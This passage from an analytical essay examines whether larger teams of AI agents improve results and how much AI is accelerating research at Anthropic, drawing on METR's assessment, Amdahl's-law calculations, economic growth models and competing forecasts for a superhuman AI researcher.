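Controlled experiments provide better evidence, although on much smaller teams. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations on six benchmarks. Teams and single agents had the same tools, prompts and computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse.

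Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time, because there was less room to improve and coordination still added overhead. Errors multiplied 17.2-fold when agents worked independently, but only 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work. Kim and colleagues' statistical model accounts for only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, though it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 per cent of held-out configurations.

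These experiments divided a fixed budget among more agents, so each agent had less to work with. OpenAI multiplied the budget instead. It did the same on a small scale in July 2026, when *GPT‑5.6* (2026) introduced a setting that runs four agents in parallel. Using four agents instead of one raised scores from 88.8 to 91.9 per cent on command-line tasks, from 90.4 to 92.2 per cent on web research and from 71.2 to 74.3 per cent on a software security test. The four agents finished sooner but used more tokens. The gains are small, partly because two of the scores were already close to the maximum.

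#### Larger teams

More recent work has tested up to 100 agents. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), adding agents that worked separately helped only when one of them beat the best attempt so far, and the gains soon became small. On every task, 20 separate agents achieved 60 to 94 per cent of the improvement that about 100 did. Teams whose agents communicated kept improving for longer. Between 10 and 20 agents, each additional agent raised the teams' score by 1.27 per cent, twice the gain for separate agents.

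The researchers then divided 100 agents into teams of various sizes. Medium-sized teams did better than 100 separate agents or a single team of 100. OpenAI's run does not fit this pattern neatly, because the successful group had about 10,000 members. The best team size may be larger for stronger models or harder problems, or a smaller group might have done just as well.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when teams of agents built web applications, token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents and rose as teams grew beyond that. Total token use rose throughout, so a team with low use per agent can still use more tokens than a single agent. Token use also doesn't measure the quality of the software.

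Even agents that share what they learn can run out of new ideas. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents beat a single agent on three of four research and programming tasks, by 21 per cent on one. They did no better on the fourth, which was research on training a small language model. Progress slowed as the agents' sessions grew longer, even when the agents exchanged messages. A communicating team that continued its existing sessions for another 30 proposals per agent gained only 1.4 per cent. On one task, a team that periodically discarded its sessions finished 15 per cent ahead of the parallel agents.

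This makes the six-year run by a single agent look less realistic. It also suggests another explanation for OpenAI's success. New prompts containing selected findings may have helped the groups abandon unproductive lines of work. OpenAI has not reported whether its agents started afresh when they received those prompts.

More attempts are also worth making when a program can check the answer. In that case, increasing the number of independent attempts often keeps solving more problems over several orders of magnitude. Without such a program, methods for choosing among the attempts level off after several hundred, so someone who ran ten thousand attempts at a business strategy would still have to find the good one.

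#### Steps that depend on one another

Whether more agents help also depends on how the steps of a task are connected. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates tasks as networks of steps, in which each step can begin only after the steps it builds on are complete. A coordinator assigns agents to steps that are ready. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps of one hour each, and the longest chain of dependent steps contains 50. One agent needs 1,000 hours, and no number of agents can finish in under 50. Twenty agents could finish in 50 hours if enough steps were always ready, and a 21st would then save no time.

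Chai scores the simulated runs by the share of steps completed and by the best single result, and the two scores can favour different arrangements. The first score matters to a firm that needs a complete billing system, while a search for one proof can succeed even if thousands of other lines of work are left unfinished.

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, concludes from the available experiments that more agents mostly bring speed, and that their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly. Naam then extends the curves from experiments with up to 100 agents to a billion agents, a much larger extrapolation than the one in the table above. The Navier–Stokes run makes it harder to be confident that large teams can't solve very hard problems, but it doesn't refute Naam's conclusion, since the model, rather than the number of agents, may explain its success.

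Trammell proposes giving larger and larger populations of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show how many agents can work on a problem before extra ones begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools change that number. Trammell also warns that copies of a model share the same biases, so a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. OpenAI's instruction to try a diversity of approaches addresses that weakness, but OpenAI has not published a test of how well the instruction worked.

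### Serial insight and checkable goals

Liang argues that agents exploit existing knowledge well but do not speed up exploration at the frontier, where a "serial insight chain" limits progress. In this run, the part of that chain that came after the launch took at most 88 hours. Each agent used an average of 13 million tokens in that time, which by Patel's conversion is about five months of one person's full-time thinking. The earlier part took much longer, because the agents began with methods that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years.

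The proof builds on ideas that had been available since 2023, but making the force smooth was still an unsolved problem at the frontier of the subject. One could call the proof exploitation of known ideas, but if every discovery that builds on earlier work counts as exploitation, hardly any research counts as exploration, and the claim can't be tested.

Liang's paper also makes an exception that covers this case, listing "math with proofs" among the tasks that AI can rapidly automate, because a machine can check the result. But even with complete checking, a fifth of the effort that novelty requires remains in the model, so human effort still grows in proportion to the task.

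That prediction does not seem to fit the run. If the search had required 100,000 novel decisions, people would have had to contribute the equivalent of 20,000 of them. They wrote prompts, moved agents and combined findings, and OpenAI reports no requests from the agents for help with the steps of the proof. Constant effort fits the run better, although nobody can rule out a small linear term without records of staff time.

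The difficulty comes from two meanings of "novel". Liang calls a decision novel if the agent can't predict what the person wants, whereas in ordinary usage it is novel if nobody knows the answer. Most decisions in a billing system are novel only in Liang's sense, because the client knows which discount to offer and the agent doesn't. In the Navier–Stokes proof, nobody knew how to make the force smooth, but any method was acceptable as long as the proof was valid. The novel fraction in Liang's sense was therefore close to zero, and the model should predict very little specification effort.

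Frontier research in the paper's sense combines both kinds of novelty. A laboratory that wants a better way to train models may not know how to find one, and may learn which improvements it values only as it works. The proof is little evidence of how well parallel agents would do at such research, but it shows that a problem can be very hard for mathematicians without requiring many human decisions.

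People's preferences mattered again once the proofs were finished. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof of the pair's Euler result "the most horrendous I have ever read", and apologised that one of their papers was "AI slop". The pair had hoped to spend longer on a more elegant version. A computer can certify a proof of any length with little extra human work, but mathematicians who want to understand the proof have to read it, which takes longer when it has more steps.

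## Research at Anthropic: far more code, progress about twice as fast

Research at an AI laboratory is a better test of how far people's part of the work can shrink than the Navier–Stokes proof, which a computer could certify. It leaves people many decisions that no program can certify, such as whether a new way of training a model is worth adopting. Outsiders have looked most closely at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its engineers now produce dozens of times as much code as in 2024, but its models appear to be improving only about twice as fast as before.

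### METR's eleven weeks at the company

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and reported their findings in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

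Between March 2024 and October 2025, Anthropic's models got better at clearly specified tasks at a certain pace, and most of the team judged that the pace had since probably doubled. The public evidence is mainly AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025. If new models used to add 10 points a year, progress 1.9 times as fast would mean they now add 19.

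| Basis of the estimate | Rate compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. It covers only the error in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are produce a wider range, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

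METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the apparent acceleration comes from a starting point that was too low. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison misleading.

The estimate also counts unreleased models, because METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the newest internal models raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. They also make a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump. However, Anthropic had a rather slow period before late 2025, which makes later progress look faster by comparison.

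#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration now. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. If a laboratory doubles its pace partly by adding people, it has not halved the human work behind each improvement.

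*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Readers can't check this conclusion because Anthropic removed the details about bottlenecks. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, on the grounds that this information could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

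Anthropic's own estimate is close to METR's. In August it announced that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

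### Forty-five times as much code

Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic disclosed both figures in documents filed before its stock market listing, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The first figure covers only who wrote the code, and an engineer may still have decided what it should do and reviewed it.

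A quarter earlier, Anthropic had put the increase at 8 times in *When AI Builds Itself*. The two figures may not be comparable, because the earlier one describes the typical engineer, while the later one seems to be an average, which a few very heavy users could raise a lot. Anthropic warned that the 8 times figure almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

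Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much a researcher's total useful output rises when they produce eight times as much code. If each line is as useful and concise as before 2025, coding agents alone more than double that output in every economic model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

To see the reasoning behind such an estimate, take the strictest case, in which every finding needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. If coding becomes instant, they can spend all their time on the other work and produce twice as many findings, which requires only twice as much code. For code to rise eightfold in this case, coding must have taken seven-eighths of their time, and for it to rise 45-fold, 98 per cent. Neither share is believable for research staff, so each finding now involves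 far more code.

The extra code could be good or bad. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because implementing an idea took a day or two, and that they now try many more. Some of these extra experiments must be worth running, but people would have run the most promising ones anyway. Agents may also write longer programs than people would for the same purpose.

Another Anthropic measure comes closer to the human part of research. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" was 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how far Claude was in charge, so a mistaken or generous rating would directly affect the figure.

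### Amdahl's law in reverse

Amdahl's law normally gives the speedup of a whole job from the share that runs faster. One can also run it backwards, from the speedup to the share. If a share p of Anthropic's research ran 45 times faster and research as a whole ran twice as fast, then

2 = 1/((1 − p) + p/45)

which gives p ≈ 0.51. The other 49 per cent did not speed up at all. Even infinitely fast coding would raise the total only to 1/0.49, or about 2.05 times the old pace.

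Work that already runs 45 times faster takes hardly any time, so with almost any starting figure, Anthropic would seem to have nearly exhausted what faster coding can do. If the true speedup of the faster part is smaller, there may be more to gain from faster coding.

| Speedup of the whole | Speedup of the faster part | Share that runs faster, p | Ceiling with p unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 45 | 0.29 | 1.41 |
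| 2 | 45 | 0.51 | 2.05 |
| 2.9 | 45 | 0.67 | 3.03 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.57 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 4 |

If the volume of code exaggerates the gain in speed, and engineers do this part of their work only three times faster, the pace could still double again.

The inputs do not match exactly. The figure of 45 compares one quarter of 2026 with the average for 2024. METR's factor of 2 compares the year to October 2026 with the previous nineteen months, when agents already wrote some of the code. Amdahl's law also assumes the job stays the same, but people at Anthropic now apparently run experiments they would once have skipped.

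The slow 49 per cent is not all human work either. Part of it is waiting for chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, separates people from computing power and reaches a very different view of how much human work remains. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. A model's ability depends on training compute and on better algorithms, which make the same compute go further. If each used to contribute half the progress and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
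2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and can partly replace each other, the pace rises only with the square root of labour. Researchers must then get through 4 to 9 times as much work.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the requirement grows over time. After several months of faster progress, Cotra's estimate is about 10 times, with a wide margin either way.

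Cotra's factor of 10 means that researchers would have to do everything ten times faster, including thinking, reading and talking to one another. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this serial labour acceleration. A value of 4 means that the company would be equally happy to keep AI or to give it up and have technical staff who could work four hours in every hour without tiring. Faster typing alone could not produce a value of 10, because by Amdahl's law a tenfold speedup requires AI to leave at most a tenth of a researcher's old workload untouched. The backward calculation gave an untouched share of 49 per cent.

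Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff put their speedup at about 12 times. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the figure comes from informal emoji polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. People asked about a new tool also tend to think of the tasks it made faster and forget those that now take up most of their day. The step from 2–3 to 4–9 depends entirely on how well labour can replace computing power.

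### When the human share keeps falling

All these ceilings assume that the share of work left to people stays the same. Amdahl's formula limits the speedup to 1/ν, where ν is that share, so the ceiling doubles every year if ν halves every year. The last column below assumes that everything outside ν runs 45 times faster.

| Year | Human share, ν | Ceiling, 1/ν | Speedup reached |
|---|---|---|---|
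| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 8 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 16 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 64 | 27 |

By the fifth year the agents' own speed has become the tighter limit, so they would need to get faster as well.

None of this changes the scaling exponent, but over time it can reduce human effort as much as a lower exponent would. Suppose a laboratory doubles the size of its projects every year for ten years, so they end up 1,024 times larger. If effort scales linearly with size and ν stays constant, human effort per project also grows 1,024-fold. If effort scales with the square root of size, it grows 32-fold. If effort scales linearly but ν halves each year, it does not grow.

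A lower exponent helps as soon as someone orders a larger project, but the benefit of a falling ν takes time to arrive, and ν has to keep falling. If ν stopped at 0.1 in the third year, the laboratory's human effort would from then on double whenever the size of its projects doubled.

#### Steady growth or a change of regime

Economists have studied the same process in whole economies. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a growth model to explain how automation could go on for well over a century without speeding up growth. In the model, production consists of many tasks that can't easily replace one another. Machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest.

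Suppose that every year machines take over half of the tasks that people still do. The same workforce can then put twice as much labour into each remaining task. If there are enough machines for the automated tasks and no task can substitute for another, output doubles. The next year machines take over half of what remains, and output doubles again. Automating a constant share of the remaining tasks each year therefore gives a constant growth rate, even though people's share of all tasks approaches zero.

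When tasks can partly replace one another, the same automation goes further. With an elasticity of substitution σ below 1, the ceiling on output is

(1/ν)^(1/(1−σ))

The ceiling is 1/ν at σ = 0. At σ = 0.5 it is 1/ν², so each halving of the human share quadruples it. In the research version of the model, automation has the same effect as hiring. A laboratory with a fixed number of researchers can keep up its pace, even as ideas get harder to find, if it keeps automating parts of their work.

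Under full automation, the number of people no longer limits output, because they have no tasks left. Output then grows with the number of machines, and an economy can build more of them. If the machines also do all the research, each improvement helps them find the next one, and growth can accelerate unless ideas get harder to find too quickly.

So it matters a great deal whether the human share shrinks by a constant proportion or reaches zero. Anthropic's two figures for the work that Claude leads fit either pattern. The table extends them from August 2026 to the end of 2027 in three ways, assuming the February share was 1 per cent.

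| Assumption | Share still led by people at the end of 2027 | 1/ν |
|---|---|---|
| Claude takes over a constant proportion of what remains | 34% | 3 |
| Claude's share rises by the same number of points each month | 7% | 14 |
| Claude's share follows an S-curve | Under 0.1% | Over 1,000 |

Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most internal research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. That is close to the middle row. We can't tell from two points which row is right. The last column is also only a rough guide, because people supervise what Claude leads and Claude does much of the work in projects that people lead.

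#### Weak links

More recent work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti explains why even rapid automation may have modest effects for a long time. A product that needs a hundred steps can be held up by the one step that machines do not do, and they call these slow tasks weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimated how much automation had contributed to past growth in the United States and projected the process forward. In their projections, growth speeds up slowly, over decades, because the tasks still left to people limit output even as machines improve quickly at the others.

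Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the result at Anthropic rules out the strongest views of this kind, which treat computing power as a strict bottleneck. Research labour grew much faster than before, while computing power kept growing at the same rate. If these views were right, the extra labour would have achieved very little, but progress became about twice as fast.

How much this rules out depends on which of METR's figures is right. Cotra's first step requires algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is more than the doubling that unlimited labour could bring at σ = 0.5. But if Anthropic's overall pace rose only 1.4-fold, and compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, algorithms would have had to improve 1.8 times as fast. That is less than double, so a fairly severe bottleneck could still exist.

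Davidson also expects a shortage of computing power could begin to matter later, and considers this the most plausible form of the bottleneck view. Some new algorithms may work only in very large models, so nobody could discover them without more training compute. Part of the recent acceleration also came from progress becoming easier, for example in reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. Davidson concludes that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than expected, but is only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating.

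### Three forecasts

Ajeya Cotra's forecast follows from the calculation of labour uplift. If researchers already get ten times as much done, better models will soon multiply that again, and Cotra writes that the naive extrapolation "implies superintelligence within a year". The forecast holds only if the acceleration compounds, which requires each generation of models to shrink the part of research that models don't speed up. To become 50 times faster, for example, a researcher can have at most 2 per cent of the old workload left.

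Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project make the most detailed use of METR's results. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the team calculates that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Attributing 80 per cent of a doubling to AI gives about the same figure, since 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74. The result surprised them because in August even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of reaching 1.7 by November.

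Their main milestone is a superhuman AI researcher. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world without AI. Kokotajlo previously gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. Now the whole team expects it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development down. They used several methods:

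| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of their speedup | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
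| Keep only runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

Several of the simple extrapolations may be too slow because they leave out any further speedup from automation, which the full model includes. When the team also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the full model gave later dates, because the growth from 1.2 to 1.7 was slower than in most runs that reached 1.7 by November.

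The growth is still remarkable. The preferred method for forecasting automated coding in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) was to estimate how often the speedup minus 1 doubles. If we apply that method to overall progress, the excess rises from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, so it doubles about every 3.3 months. Another year at that rate would make progress nearly ten times as fast as it was historically. This projection is very uncertain because it rests on only two numbers, one of which is an assumption and the other a guess based on another guess.

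The methods share a weakness, even though they look independent. All of them extend some trend until the human part of AI research is gone, and none allows for a minimum below which that part can't shrink. If people's judgement turned out to be hard to replace on the last few per cent of decisions, every date in the table would be too early.

METR's more recent tests, which include tasks that call for judgement, give some reason for doubt. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes these tasks. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But their abilities kept growing exponentially on tasks that a computer can check. METR's assessment of Anthropic likewise found that AI could not yet make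 highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs of this.

Designing a useful evaluation is much closer to research taste than writing code is. It is also novel in Liang's sense, since the designer has to work out what the people at METR would want to know. But these tests describe models at one moment, so they don't show how fast the gap is closing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

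Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with Kokotajlo published on 27 November, he gave about a 20 per cent chance of AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Kokotajlo and Erdil differ mostly over what happens when the supply of chips and real-world data is fixed. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI does all the research, it will probably learn to use the same resources so much better that progress speeds up a lot, and that weaknesses such as needing too much data will soon disappear. That would require improvements to keep making the next ones easier through many tenfold gains in efficiency. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 per cent chance over three years and thinks the evidence does not justify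 more. In Erdil's view, having AI do all the research would not be enough, because chips and data could still hold progress back.

Their dates also differ partly because they refer to different milestones. Full automation covers far more than AI research, including physical work, and Erdil expects robots in 2027 to fold laundry at roughly human speed. A laboratory could hand over all its research to AI years before all other work was automated.
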